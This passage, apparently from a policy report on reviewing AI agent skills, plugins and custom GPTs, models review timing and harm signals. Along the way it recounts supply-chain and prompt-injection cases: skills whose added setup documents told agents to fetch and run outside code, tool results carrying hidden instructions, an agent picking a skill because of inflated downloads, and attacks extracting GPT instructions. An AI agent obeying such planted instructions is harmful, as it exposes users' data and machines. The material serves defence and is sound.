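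K / (1 + (K/N − 1) × 2^(−R/d))

where d is the doubling time while the audience is still small. If 200,000 people would ever want the skill in the example, it has about 125,000 users after the 10-day review. That is 115,000 more than at the threshold, instead of 310,000. If only 50,000 people would ever want it, it has about 44,000.

So the delay exposes fewer people, but the decision comes too late for most of the people it could have protected. In the second case, 89% of the people who will ever install the skill already have it by then. A refusal would keep the skill from fewer than 6,000 others, though it could still help existing users if the host can disable installed copies.

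Facebook has had the same difficulty with viral posts. According to *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, the viral posts that Facebook removed went on attracting engagement for 1.4 times as long as other removed posts, which left more time to intervene. But Facebook also took 1.2 times as long to remove them, and removal prevented 22.0% of their predicted engagement, compared with 20.5% for the other posts.

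### Three rules for the waiting period

A host can handle growth during a review in three ways. A *hard cap* prevents anyone beyond the 10,000th user from installing the artifact until the host approves it, though the builder can apply for approval at any time. With a *block on new installs*, the review starts automatically at 10,000 users, and nobody else can install the artifact until the host decides. *Continued growth* lets people keep installing the artifact during the review. Google uses a hard cap for apps that request sensitive data, while Discord now lets apps keep growing.

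The table compares these rules for the skill whose audience doubles every two days, using the earlier assumption that a harmful artifact hurts 2% of its users.

| Rule | Users at the decision | People hurt if the skill is harmful | People kept waiting if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 10,000 | 200 | From none to 310,000 or more, depending on when the builder applies |
| Block on new installs | 10,000 | 200 | 310,000 |
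| Continued growth | 320,000 | 6,400 | None |

None of these rules protects the first 10,000 users, who keep running the skill during the review unless the host suspends it for them too.

Much of the burden of a hard cap depends on whether the builder foresees the growth. To get an answer before reaching 10,000 users, the builder would have to apply at about 310 users, when few people would expect the skill to become a hit. Discord's 2020 rule left less time, since growth from 76 servers to 100 takes only 19 hours at this pace.

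A block delays every harmless artifact that crosses the threshold, but most people don't wait long. Because the audience is growing so fast, most of the 310,000 would have arrived in the last few days of the block, so the average wait is about 2.6 days. The builder can lose more than a few days of use if people forget about the skill and never return.

If growth continues, 6,200 more people are hurt. They install the skill after the host has a reason to examine it, so the host should at least tell them that a review is under way.

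Whether a block is worthwhile depends on how common harmful artifacts are. If harm comes soon after installation, the block prevents the same 12 cents of harm per person as the review in the first example, so it is worthwhile if the wait costs each person less than about 12 cents. At the 0.16% base rate that Liu and colleagues found on skill hubs, the block prevents only 0.4 cents of harm per person, which almost any inconvenience outweighs. At the same base rate, it prevents 38 cents of harm per person for a skill that could cost each victim $20,000. A host can therefore justify a block most easily for artifacts that can make payments or read credentials, or that an automated scan has flagged.

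### When the host's count is wrong

These calculations assume the host knows how many users an artifact has. If the host updates its counts once a week, a skill whose user count doubles every two days could have 113,000 users by the time the host sees it has passed 10,000. Even a one-day lag raises the further audience in the main example from 310,000 to about 440,000.

Attackers can also inflate counts to make an artifact look trustworthy. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pushed the displayed downloads of a harmless test skill on ClawHub above 4,000. The skill went to the top of the chart, and The Stack reported that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. In March, the security company Silverfort inflated another test skill's count until it ranked first in its category. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 runs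 in more than 50 cities over the next six days. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it.

Silverfort's researchers also asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars, and it chose theirs, partly because of its download count. If agents install whatever ranks highest, a skill could spread faster than by word of mouth.

A malicious case followed in May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though that number was almost certainly inflated.

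Inflating downloads can work against the attacker if the host counts every download toward its review threshold. At a steady pace, the fake model would have passed 10,000 downloads in about 45 minutes, so the threshold would have alerted a reviewer that day. Li and colleagues recommend that marketplaces base reputation on verified installations instead of raw downloads. That is sensible for ranking, but a host that also used verified installations for its review threshold would ignore the fake downloads and examine the model later. The host should therefore use raw downloads to trigger reviews, even if it promotes models based on verified installations. Using raw downloads is riskier if crossing the threshold blocks new installs, because a competitor could block installs of a rival's harmless skill by inflating its downloads.

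Dividing an audience among many listings has the opposite effect, because each listing's count stays low. According to OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, the account that published 354 malicious skills on ClawHub had almost 7,000 downloads in total, or about 20 per skill. It had uploaded 28 versions of one skill. A host should add up downloads across all of an account's listings, but this account's total would still have been below 10,000.

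Republishing a skill under a new name can also reset the count. ClawHub removed a malicious skill called "clawhub" on February 3, after 7,743 downloads, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). The security company Snyk then found a renamed version that already had nearly 100 installations.

Hosts also can't see much of what happens elsewhere. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that a large deployment can count as a single download on Hugging Face, so a company that runs a model for a million customers may add only one to the count. Share counts for a link are a poor substitute, because a post with many shares doesn't always reach more people, as *Measuring and Detecting Virality on Social Media* (2023) notes about Twitter.

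Finally, some artifacts gain their audience all at once. *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement* (2024) describes a distinction between viral spread, in which people pass something on to one another, and broadcast, in which one source reaches everyone. If a newsletter with two million readers recommends a skill in the morning and 60,000 of them install it by evening, the host has no gradual growth to notice, and it makes little difference whether the threshold is 1,000 or 10,000. Only a cap that the host enforces at each installation, or a check before publication, would protect most of those readers.

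### The July 2026 campaign

The malicious skills on skills.sh that collected more than 1.7 million installs in July 2026 provide a rough test of the growth formula. One listing had 2,264 installs on July 5, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. On July 11, the day the skills became malicious, the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them. By August 2, several skills had nearly 300,000 each.

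If the first listing was one of these, its count doubled about every four days. Assuming steady growth, it would have passed 10,000 around July 14. A 10-day review starting then would have ended around July 24, with the count at about 57,000. More than four-fifths of the listing's installs came after that, so even a slow check would have prevented most of them if the reviewers had recognized the malware. Zenity Labs found the skills only on August 1, while looking for malware to discuss in a conference talk.

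A threshold based on the combined count of the six skills would probably have triggered a review sooner, but the files might still have been harmless then. The counters are also a poor guide to the number of victims, because they don't show unique users and many of the skills referred to one another. If the same people installed all six, the audience was closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and repeat installs would make it even smaller.

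The same attacker published two related packages on PyPI. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, without waiting for either to become popular. If an audience doubled every two days, only about 290 more people would join during a two-hour review that began at 10,000. But quick discovery helps only if someone acts on it, and PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until July 26.

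Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Li and colleagues conclude that response time wasn't the main limitation in this case, because copies remained in other repositories, in catalogs that had mirrored the listings and on users' machines. A block on new installs wouldn't reach those copies either, because it stops only installs that go through the host.

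### Starting the review earlier

A host could start reviewing a fast-growing artifact before its audience is large. Under one such rule, the host predicts the audience at the end of the review by multiplying the current number of users by 2^(R/d), and starts the review when the prediction reaches the threshold. The table shows the effect for a 10-day review and a threshold of 10,000 users.

| Audience doubles every | Further people reached if the review starts at 10,000 users | Users at which the review must start to finish by 10,000 |
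|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 days | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 days | 310,000 | 313 |
| 1 day | 10.2 million | 10 |

The last row shows the limit of this approach. A skill that goes from five users to 10 in a day, perhaps because its builder told some friends, would need a review, so the host would have to review much of its catalog almost as soon as it was published. A minimum of 300 users would prevent this, but a skill that doubled every day from there would have about 307,000 users by the time of the decision. An attacker could avoid the trigger by growing slowly, though slow growth also leaves more time for a review triggered by an ordinary audience threshold.

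A more elaborate forecast would allow for growth that levels off. Bhandari and colleagues adapted a curve that other researchers had used for citations of scientific papers. It predicts the number of fine-tunes that people will have made from a model t months after its release as

e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. μ sets how soon interest peaks, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ sets the eventual total. The curve fitted most models reasonably well but failed on 10 of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, including versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which were among the newest. A host needs forecasts most for new artifacts.

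Their forecast of downloads was much worse. From 20 days of data, they predicted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release in January 2025. By March 2026, all the leading Chinese language models that Lambert and Brand tracked had only 1.15 billion downloads combined. Such an inaccurate forecast could still help a host decide what to review first, since DeepSeek-R1 did become very popular, but it would not help estimate how many people a delay would affect.

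### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the host limits every new artifact to a small audience and raises the limit as evidence accumulates. It might allow 1,000 users in the first week, 10,000 in the second and no limit after that. The limit holds even when a newsletter recommends a skill, because the 1,001st reader can't install it yet. Most builders would never notice the limit, since few artifacts become popular.

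The early stages are useful only if the host can detect harm during them. Suppose a skill that deletes files hurts 2% of its first 1,000 users. If half of the victims report it, the host gets about 10 reports before anyone else can install it. If the skill instead steals passwords and only 1% of victims notice and report it, the host can expect 0.2 reports and will probably raise the limit. To catch harm that victims don't notice, the host has to examine the skill during the first stage, or run it and see where it sends data.

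Google's cap and OpenAI's selective promotion of plugins already work somewhat like a staged release. A limit would be much weaker for a downloadable fine-tune, because any of the first 1,000 users could upload a copy elsewhere.

### Slowing the spread during a review

Social media researchers have proposed a milder measure than a block, often called a *virality circuit breaker*. The platform stops recommending a fast-spreading post while it checks the facts, but people can still find and share it.

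Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated how misinformation spreads, using about 10 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of false or misleading claims about the 2020 US election. In their model, a topic's virality determines how many people post about it in each five-minute step. Virality rises with the number of followers of the people who have just posted, and decays as users tire of the topic and other topics compete for attention.

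In the simulation, removing every post on a topic after 30 minutes reduced total posts by 93.8%, while removing them after four hours reduced total posts by 55.6%. A circuit breaker that lowered virality by 10% after four hours did nearly as well as the four-hour removal, reducing total posts by 45.3%.

The 10% cut in virality can reduce posts by much more than 10%, because the number of posts in the model grows exponentially with virality. If virality is multiplying the baseline rate of posting by about 150, the cut immediately reduces posts by about 39%, and fewer posts then lower virality in the next step. A host that showed an artifact to 10% fewer people shouldn't expect the same result.

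The results are also for a platform that acts on every misleading topic, and the benefit is much smaller if it acts on only a fifth. A more modest package applied circuit breakers to 5% of content after two hours and removed a fifth of that content after four. With account bans and prompts that made people 10% less likely to share misinformation, the package reduced posts by 53.3%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't test any of this on real users, because Twitter would have had to change its rules for millions of people. They checked that the model could reproduce the spread that had occurred, which doesn't show that it predicts the effect of a hold. They also warn that the model would probably fail for stories with heavy news coverage, which spread by broadcast.

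The growth formula gives a simpler estimate for AI artifacts. Suppose that removing the skill in the main example from rankings and recommendations makes its audience double every four days instead of every two. During a 10-day review, the skill would reach about 47,000 more people instead of 310,000, a reduction of 85%. Anyone with a direct link could still install it, so a teacher who had planned a lesson around it wouldn't have to cancel. The actual slowdown depends on how many users find the skill through the host's own pages.

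ClawHub uses stronger holds, but scan results and user reports trigger them, not growth. None of the AI hosts discussed so far has published a rule that slows or pauses an artifact because its audience is growing quickly.

A host could test a two-day pause in recommendations by applying it to a random half of its fastest-growing skills while it reviews them. Within a few weeks, it would know how many installs the harmless skills lost and how many of those installs were recovered later. Measuring the harm prevented would take much longer, because few of the skills would be malicious.

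## Whether an approval stays valid when the artifact changes

When a host approves a skill that has 10,000 users, the approval covers only the files the host's reviewer saw. The approval usually stays on the listing while the skill gains its next 300,000 users, but they may install something different. The author can edit the skill or sell it to someone the host has never checked. The skill's behavior can also change without an edit, because it may depend on web pages, servers, code packages or models that other people control.

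### Edits by the author

The skills that collected 1.7 million installs in July 2026 were harmless when they first appeared. The attacker had copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and Zenity Labs found that the copied skills were identical to the originals on July 5. A reviewer that day could have noticed the look-alike publisher name but would have found no malware in the skills. On July 6 the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository, and on July 11 they added a malicious setup document to the skills. An agent would open this document only when it needed to install Paperclip. The skills' main files still described ordinary tasks, so a second reviewer who read only those files could have missed the new document.

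One listing would have passed 5,000 installs around July 9 and 10,000 around July 14, by the growth estimate in the previous section. A host that reviewed listings at 5,000 installs would therefore have seen clean skills, while one that reviewed them at 10,000 could have found the malware. The lower threshold would have produced a worse result, although it seems more cautious, unless the reviewer also examined the rest of the repository.

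The 1.7 million downloads in the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* are a sum of install counters, not a count of people. The total includes installs from before July 11, but these are probably only about 3% of it. According to TechRadar, the researchers also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved for later use. These packages were empty, so a reviewer would have found nothing in them to object to.

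### Changes outside the submitted files

A reviewer can read the outside web page that a skill sends an agent to, but can't know what the page will contain next month. In a June 2026 test by the security firm AIR, an approved skill reached about 26,000 agents before AIR changed the content it linked to, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's documentation warns of the same risk in skills that fetch outside pages.

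An MCP server has a similar problem. The submitted files give its address and describe its tools, which a reviewer can try out. But the code runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can replace it at any time.

A *dependency* is a package of someone else's code that an artifact needs to work. An author can *pin* a dependency by naming the exact version to install. Otherwise, users may get the latest version, including a malicious one from an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings. Of the 2,871 that declared dependencies, 2,830 (99%) left at least one unpinned. In 75 listings, a dependency came from an address that an outsider might be able to take over.

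Reviewers can easily find an unpinned dependency in the files, but it is harder to tell whether the dependency is the right one. The researchers' scanner could confirm that a package existed, but a look-alike registered by an attacker would also have passed. The 99% figure is the share of skills that could change in this way, and most of their dependencies will probably never turn malicious. Pinning also delays security fixes, because a pinned skill doesn't receive them until its author chooses a newer version.

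Replacing the base model can change an artifact's behavior even if its files stay the same. Suppose a skill tells an agent to "clear out old drafts". One model might ask which drafts the user means, and its successor might delete the whole folder. The new model could also be safer, for example if it more often ignores instructions hidden in an email. A file review can't detect either change, and a sandbox test covers only the model used in the test. Pandey and colleagues ran their skills with only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran most of them just once.

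A host that supplies the model can repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Rodriguez and colleagues paid 1.3 cents per GPT for their policy test, and at that rate, repeating it on 100,000 artifacts would cost about $1,300. A hub whose users choose their own models would have to test artifacts with several models, and it may not know when users switch.

### Sales and long-trusted publishers

Browser extensions, which are small programs that add features to a web browser, have had these problems longer than skills have. The developer of QuickLens, an extension that let people search with Google Lens, offered it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the listed owner changed on February 1, 2026, and that a malicious update followed on February 17. The extension kept its original function, so its 7,000 users had little reason to suspect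 anything. ShotBird, a screenshot extension from the same developer with 800 users, also turned malicious after a change of owner. Google had given both extensions its "Featured" badge.

The sale itself did not change the files. A host could have noticed it by repeating the identity check when the owner's details changed, although a seller can avoid triggering that check by handing over the account's password. A rule requiring review only for extensions with more than 10,000 users would have exempted both of them.

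A review of the QuickLens update would have found some of the problem, because the new version removed security protections from web pages and contacted an outside server every five minutes. But John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analyzed the update, found that the malicious code never appeared in the extension's source files, because the server sent it later.

The browser extension Clean Master turned malicious without any reported sale. According to Koi, it was one of five extensions that operated legitimately for years, three of them since 2018 or 2019. Clean Master had more than 200,000 installs and both "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, after the five extensions had gained over 300,000 installs, their publisher sent out a malicious update, which browsers installed automatically. The new version recorded every website a person visited and checked hourly for further code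 to run. It behaved harmlessly if someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect it. If the early versions were as clean as Koi believes, a stricter first review would not have prevented this.

Koi concludes that extension stores review submissions but don't monitor extensions after approval. The company sells software for such monitoring, and its own report weakens the claim a little, because stores had removed the same group's earlier extensions within weeks or months. Koi also found extensions still available in Microsoft's Edge store, including one with 3 million installs. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware*) that it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious. So stores do act after approval, but in this case only after a large audience had installed the extensions.

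Some malicious updates are easier to find. In July 2026 the security company Stripe OLT found hidden code for collecting browsing history in the official version of ModHeader, a tool for web developers with 900,000 Chrome users. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) reports more than 1.6 million installs across Chrome and Edge. The code was switched off, and there was no evidence that any data had left users' browsers. Because the code was in the files, a review of the update could have caught it before anyone switched it on.

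### What OpenAI checks after approval

OpenAI repeats part of its plugin review automatically. It periodically fetches the list of tools from a plugin's MCP server and compares each tool's description, accepted inputs and labels with the published version.

Suppose the bookshop from the earlier example adds a tool for reserving books, changes its stock search so that customers can choose a branch, and deletes a tool for buying gift cards. At the next scan, OpenAI removes the gift card tool immediately. The reservation tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and the stock search keeps its old definition until the new one passes. Each tool passes or waits separately, and an unfinished check doesn't count as a pass.

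The rules are stricter for skills inside a plugin. If the shop edits one, it must submit a new version, which starts a new review. If the shop moves its server to a different domain, it must submit a new plugin.

These checks make it hard for a developer to add a dangerous tool openly after approval, but they don't cover the server's code. OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the code behind it. The shop can change that code, or the results it returns, without a new review, and the change takes effect at once. For example, the server could start copying customers' addresses, or the stock search could start returning text with hidden instructions for the assistant.

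OpenAI can't reasonably approve every live result, since a bookshop's stock changes all day. But it could send test requests at unpredictable times from accounts that look like ordinary customers', and compare the answers with those it received during review. That might reveal hidden instructions in the results. It wouldn't reveal the copying of addresses, because the customer would get the same answer either way. OpenAI's server requirements also don't specify the interval between scans or what happens when a plugin's owner sells it.

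### When to review again

The simplest way to keep approvals current is to require renewal on a fixed schedule. Discord makes developers reapply every year for access to sensitive data, and Google requires yearly security assessments for some apps. If an artifact turns harmful at a random point in the year, a yearly review comes six months later on average. That is too late to stop theft, but the review can catch gradual changes, such as when an app drops a feature but keeps collecting data for it.

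A host can also review an artifact again when something about it changes. The table shows when different triggers would have led to a new review in three of these cases. The audience trigger is assumed to apply at 1,000 users, 10,000, 100,000 and so on.

| Trigger | July 2026 skills | QuickLens | Clean Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the files | July 11, when the malicious document arrived | February 17, with the malicious update | Mid-2024, with the malicious update |
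| New owner | No sale reported | February 1, 16 days before the update | No sale reported |
| New permissions | No binding permissions to compare | February 17 | None reported |
| Tenfold growth | About July 14 and July 27 | Probably before the sale | Probably before the update |
| One year since publication | July 2027, long after removal | October 2026, eight months late | Up to a year late |

Only the first trigger works in all three cases, but it also fires most often, and a busy hub gets far more edits than people can read. A host can scan every edit automatically and send a person only those that add something important, such as access to credentials, a new outside address or an instruction to install software. The document that the attacker added to the July skills contained instructions for agents to download and run outside code, so it would have qualified for human review.

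A jump in capability is a useful trigger for a new review because it often accompanies an attack. The QuickLens update requested new browser permissions, according to SC Media. A skill's declared permissions don't restrict what it can do, so the host would have to infer new capabilities by comparing the old and new files. This trigger fails when the artifact already has all the access an attacker needs. Koi makes this point about WeTab, the extension with 3 million installs, which could already read every web address and cookie.

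Reviewing an artifact each time its audience grows tenfold takes little work, because an artifact with a million users will have had only four reviews. These reviews would have given a host two chances to find the July malware after it arrived. They don't help with an artifact like Clean Master, whose audience was already large.

The host can avoid some repeat reviews by limiting what can change. The July listings followed a repository that the attacker could edit. If skills.sh had distributed a stored copy of each approved version, users would have kept getting the harmless copies until a new version passed a check. A host could also store the documents that a skill links to and require authors to pin dependencies. Urgent security fixes would then need a fast route through review. A live server can't be frozen, so it needs continued testing.

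### Effort at entry or over the artifact's life

Suppose a host has 1,000 popular artifacts and can have people review each one twice. Ten of the artifacts are harmful from the start, another ten become harmful after an update, and each review catches 60% of the harmful artifacts it examines. If the host does both reviews at entry, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, it catches 8.4 of the first ten on average and none of the second ten. If it does one review at entry and one at the update, it catches six from each group, or 12 in total.

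The later review is worth less if users have already suffered some of the harm. If half the harm from the updated artifacts comes before the review, those six catches count as three, and the total is nine, still slightly better than 8.4. On these assumptions, spreading the reviews out is better whenever more than eight artifacts turn harmful later for every ten that are harmful at entry. If the host reviews each update before releasing it, the review comes before any harm, and that threshold of eight falls to four.

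Nobody knows the true ratio for AI artifacts, and it depends on the host's policy. When ClawHub checked almost nothing, attackers uploaded openly malicious skills because they had no reason to wait. Apple checks every app, and the developers of many fraudulent apps it removed in 2025 had waited until after approval to alter them. A stricter entry check probably leads more attackers to change their artifacts after approval, which makes each additional hour of checking at entry less useful.

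A host should therefore still scan everything at entry, since scanning takes little effort, and require a person's approval for the most dangerous combinations of capabilities. Its reviewers should spend most of their remaining time on significant changes to artifacts that many people already use or that have powerful access. Holding an update until the review ends protects existing users, who can keep running the old version. If the review starts after release, the host may remove the listing while the harmful version stays on people's machines. Users who had installed the July skills, for example, had to delete them themselves.

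Fine-tunes are an exception, because a downloaded model doesn't change unless its user replaces it. The review before the first download therefore matters most for fine-tunes.

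## Which review signals predict harm

A host can't have people read every update, so it needs quick signals to decide which artifacts to examine. Possible signals include an artifact's popularity, ratings, publisher, declared permissions, scan results and user complaints. Researchers have tested several of these, mostly on skills. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they tested the signals against different outcomes.

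### Four outcomes that studies call harm

A *policy violation* breaks one of the host's rules, even if every user is happy. The "girlfriend" GPTs, for example, broke OpenAI's rules. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone other than the publisher could exploit, such as an unpinned dependency in a skill published in good faith. *Malicious intent* means the publisher built the artifact to do damage. *Injury* means someone lost money, data or an opportunity.

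Any of these can occur without the others. The job-screening skill described earlier might break no rule, contain no weakness and have an honest author, yet harm thousands of applicants. A password stealer that nobody installs is malicious but harms no one.

None of the studies of skills and GPTs in this section counts the people an artifact hurt, because researchers can see files and download counts but not victims' losses. The nearest figures are estimates for whole campaigns, such as Tencent's estimate that one campaign stole $2.3 million in cryptocurrency. A host could get better data by surveying a sample of people who had installed each removed skill and a similar sample who had installed ordinary skills, asking both about stolen accounts and unexplained charges. Without such data, a signal that "predicts harm" usually predicts only that a scanner or reviewer will object to the artifact.

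Studies of live catalogs also miss whatever the host has already removed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, reports that 17.3% of skills had disappeared before the researchers could analyze them. The missing skills probably included some of the most harmful ones.

### Popularity

Pandey and colleagues divided their 6,309 skills into popularity bands, using stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub. For each band, the table gives the share of skills with signs of malicious intent and the share with at least medium exposure or a specific weakness.

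| Marketplace and measure | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp, signs of malice | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub, signs of malice | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| skillsmp, exposure or weakness | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| ClawHub, exposure or weakness | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |

Stars didn't predict malice. Downloads may have predicted it slightly. The gap between ClawHub's lowest and highest download bands is probably real, but the differences between neighboring bands could be due to chance. ClawHub's overall rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6% when the researchers added more listings, so these figures depend heavily on the sample. Exposure rose with popularity on both marketplaces, probably because people prefer tools that do more.

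The sample left out unused skills and the most popular ones, which already get plenty of scrutiny, so it can't show whether the most popular skills are safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found almost no critical problems in the top 100 skills on Skills.sh, compared with up to 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub. But they didn't scan the rest of Skills.sh, so the difference may be due to the hub rather than the skills' popularity.

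*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared how often scanners flagged popular skills and skills overall on Skills.sh. Of all skills, 19.3% had a flag from at least one scanner, compared with 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installs and 21.4% of those in code repositories with more than 1,000 stars. These differences are small, and most of the flags were probably false alarms.

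*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and found potential risks in 30.4% of them. The share stayed between about 20% and 35% across groups of 100 skills ordered by download rank. The paper reports that more than 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% that passed with minor findings. The audit also included no unpopular skills, so it can't show that popular skills are as risky as obscure ones. The verdicts also depended on the model. Among the top 20 skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45% as needing review and GPT-5.2-Codex marked 5%.

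Custom GPTs show a similar pattern for vulnerability. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks on 14,904 GPTs. One attack asked the GPT to reveal its hidden instructions, and another asked it to write a phishing email. Because publishers can inflate conversation counts, the researchers ranked GPTs by a score that also included ratings and other measures. GPTs in the middle and bottom groups were somewhat more vulnerable than those in the top 35%, but phishing requests succeeded more than 90% of the time at every level of popularity.

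This test had little chance of finding a strong effect, because one of the attacks worked on 96.5% of the GPTs. It also measured whether a user could trick a GPT into misbehaving, not whether the GPT would harm an honest user. Rodriguez and colleagues found no correlation between policy violations and popularity.

Popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether an artifact is harmful, but it predicts well how many people a harmful one would hurt. The break-even formula treats these separately, as q and n. Suppose a skill with 100 users has a 4.6% chance of being harmful, a skill with 10,000 users has a 2.0% chance, and a harmful skill hurts 2% of its users. The expected number of victims is about 0.09 for the first skill and 4 for the second. The popular skill is less than half as likely to be harmful, but reviewing it prevents more than 40 times as much expected harm. Skipping review of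 popular skills because their download counts look reassuring would be a serious mistake.

### Ratings and publishers

Researchers have studied ratings less. The GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues examined averaged 4.13 out of 5, but had only about eight reviews each for about 1,200 conversations. Users can rate whether a tool works, but they usually can't tell whether it also copies their passwords. The malicious prediction-market skills that Koi found on ClawHub did work, so they could have earned honest five-star reviews. Attackers can also fake ratings. Li and colleagues report that the February campaign inflated ratings and download counts to rank its skills above legitimate ones.

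A publisher's record is more informative, at least about careless work. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found patterns that deserved review in 26.1% of all skills, but the rate among the 15 most prolific publishers ranged from 16.9% to 72.0%. A host with few reviewers could reasonably start with the publisher at 72%. It shouldn't hold a single flag against a publisher, though, because 64% of the skill authors in the study had at least one flagged skill.

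Past behavior is less useful for finding malicious publishers before they do damage. The same study found that 71 publishers were responsible for the 87 skills with the most dangerous patterns, such as credential theft or deliberately obscured code. Most had only one such skill, so there was no earlier offense to find.

In large campaigns, finding one malicious skill can expose many others, because a single publisher may be behind them. Li and colleagues report that one account published 677 of the at least 1,184 malicious skills in the February campaign. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity to one actor. Once a host confirms that a skill is malicious, it should immediately check everything else from that publisher. But Li and colleagues point out that nobody could have distinguished the February campaign's 12 accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

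A host could be stricter with accounts that are new or have few followers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that 11% of skill authors had accounts less than a year old, so a one-year minimum would affect relatively few of them. Requiring 10 followers would affect more than half. Neither rule would stop an attacker who bought or stole an established account.

Attackers can also take over abandoned account names. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven GitHub repositories with abandoned account names. Anyone who registered one of those names could have replaced the skills its listings pointed to. One listing had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this.

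Repositories that contained flagged skills showed no clear difference in age, activity or popularity from 1,500 random repositories. This is only weak evidence that a repository's history doesn't help predict harm, because nearly all the flagged skills turned out to look harmless, so the comparison was mostly between two groups of ordinary projects.

A trusted author doesn't guarantee a safe skill either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku streaming devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The researchers saw no malice in it, but ClawHub's automated review marked it suspicious because it could also accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, without properly explaining this or clearly limiting who could send them.

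Verified identity might be a better signal, but there is little data on it. Li and colleagues say that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so researchers can't compare verified publishers with anonymous ones.

A host can sometimes connect anonymous accounts through the servers their skills contact. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) found 19 malicious skills that fell into five groups. The skills in each group came from apparently unrelated authors but used the same attacker-controlled infrastructure. They consider shared infrastructure the most reliable sign of a campaign at scale. An attacker can hide the connection by giving each account its own server, but that takes more work than opening another account.

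### Declared permissions and actual contents

Declared permissions are a weak signal for skills, since most authors leave them out or list them incompletely. Pandey and colleagues found that ClawHub skills declared permissions more often than skillsmp skills (17.7% versus 9.9%), but that ClawHub's declarations were more often incomplete (88% versus 31%).

An artifact's files are more informative. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills that included scripts as for those that didn't. Given the study's overall rate, that implies vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of skills with scripts and 24% of those without. Some of the gap may exist because the scanner had more code to search in skills with scripts.

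The kind of access matters too. One of ClawHub's scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for risky instructions and excessive access. In the data from Koc and colleagues, it flagged dangerous code execution in 5.2% of the skills that ClawHub judged suspicious and 0.7% of those it judged clean. The rates for warnings about sending data out were much closer, at 3.9% and 2.9%. Many legitimate skills have to send data somewhere, such as one that summarizes email and posts the summary to a chosen channel. However, ClawHub's review used SkillSpector's results in reaching its verdicts, so the two aren't independent.

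### Base rates

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if harmful artifacts are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of harmful artifacts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a host runs it on 10,000 artifacts, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of the harmful artifacts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged artifacts that are harmful, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

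If 500 of the 10,000 are harmful, the same scanner flags 450 of them and 475 harmless ones. Its precision is then about 49%, although the scanner itself hasn't changed. With q as the base rate, s as the catch rate and w as the share of harmless artifacts that it wrongly flags, the general formula is

precision = (q × s) / (q × s + (1 − q) × w)

At the 0.16% base rate from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, fewer than 3% of the scanner's warnings would be correct, close to the earlier estimate for skill-vetter. Users who see such a warning should suspect a false alarm, but a reviewer should still check the artifact.

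When few artifacts are harmful, a host gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few harmful ones. If 1% of artifacts are harmful, catching all of them would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%.

### How scanners perform on real catalogs

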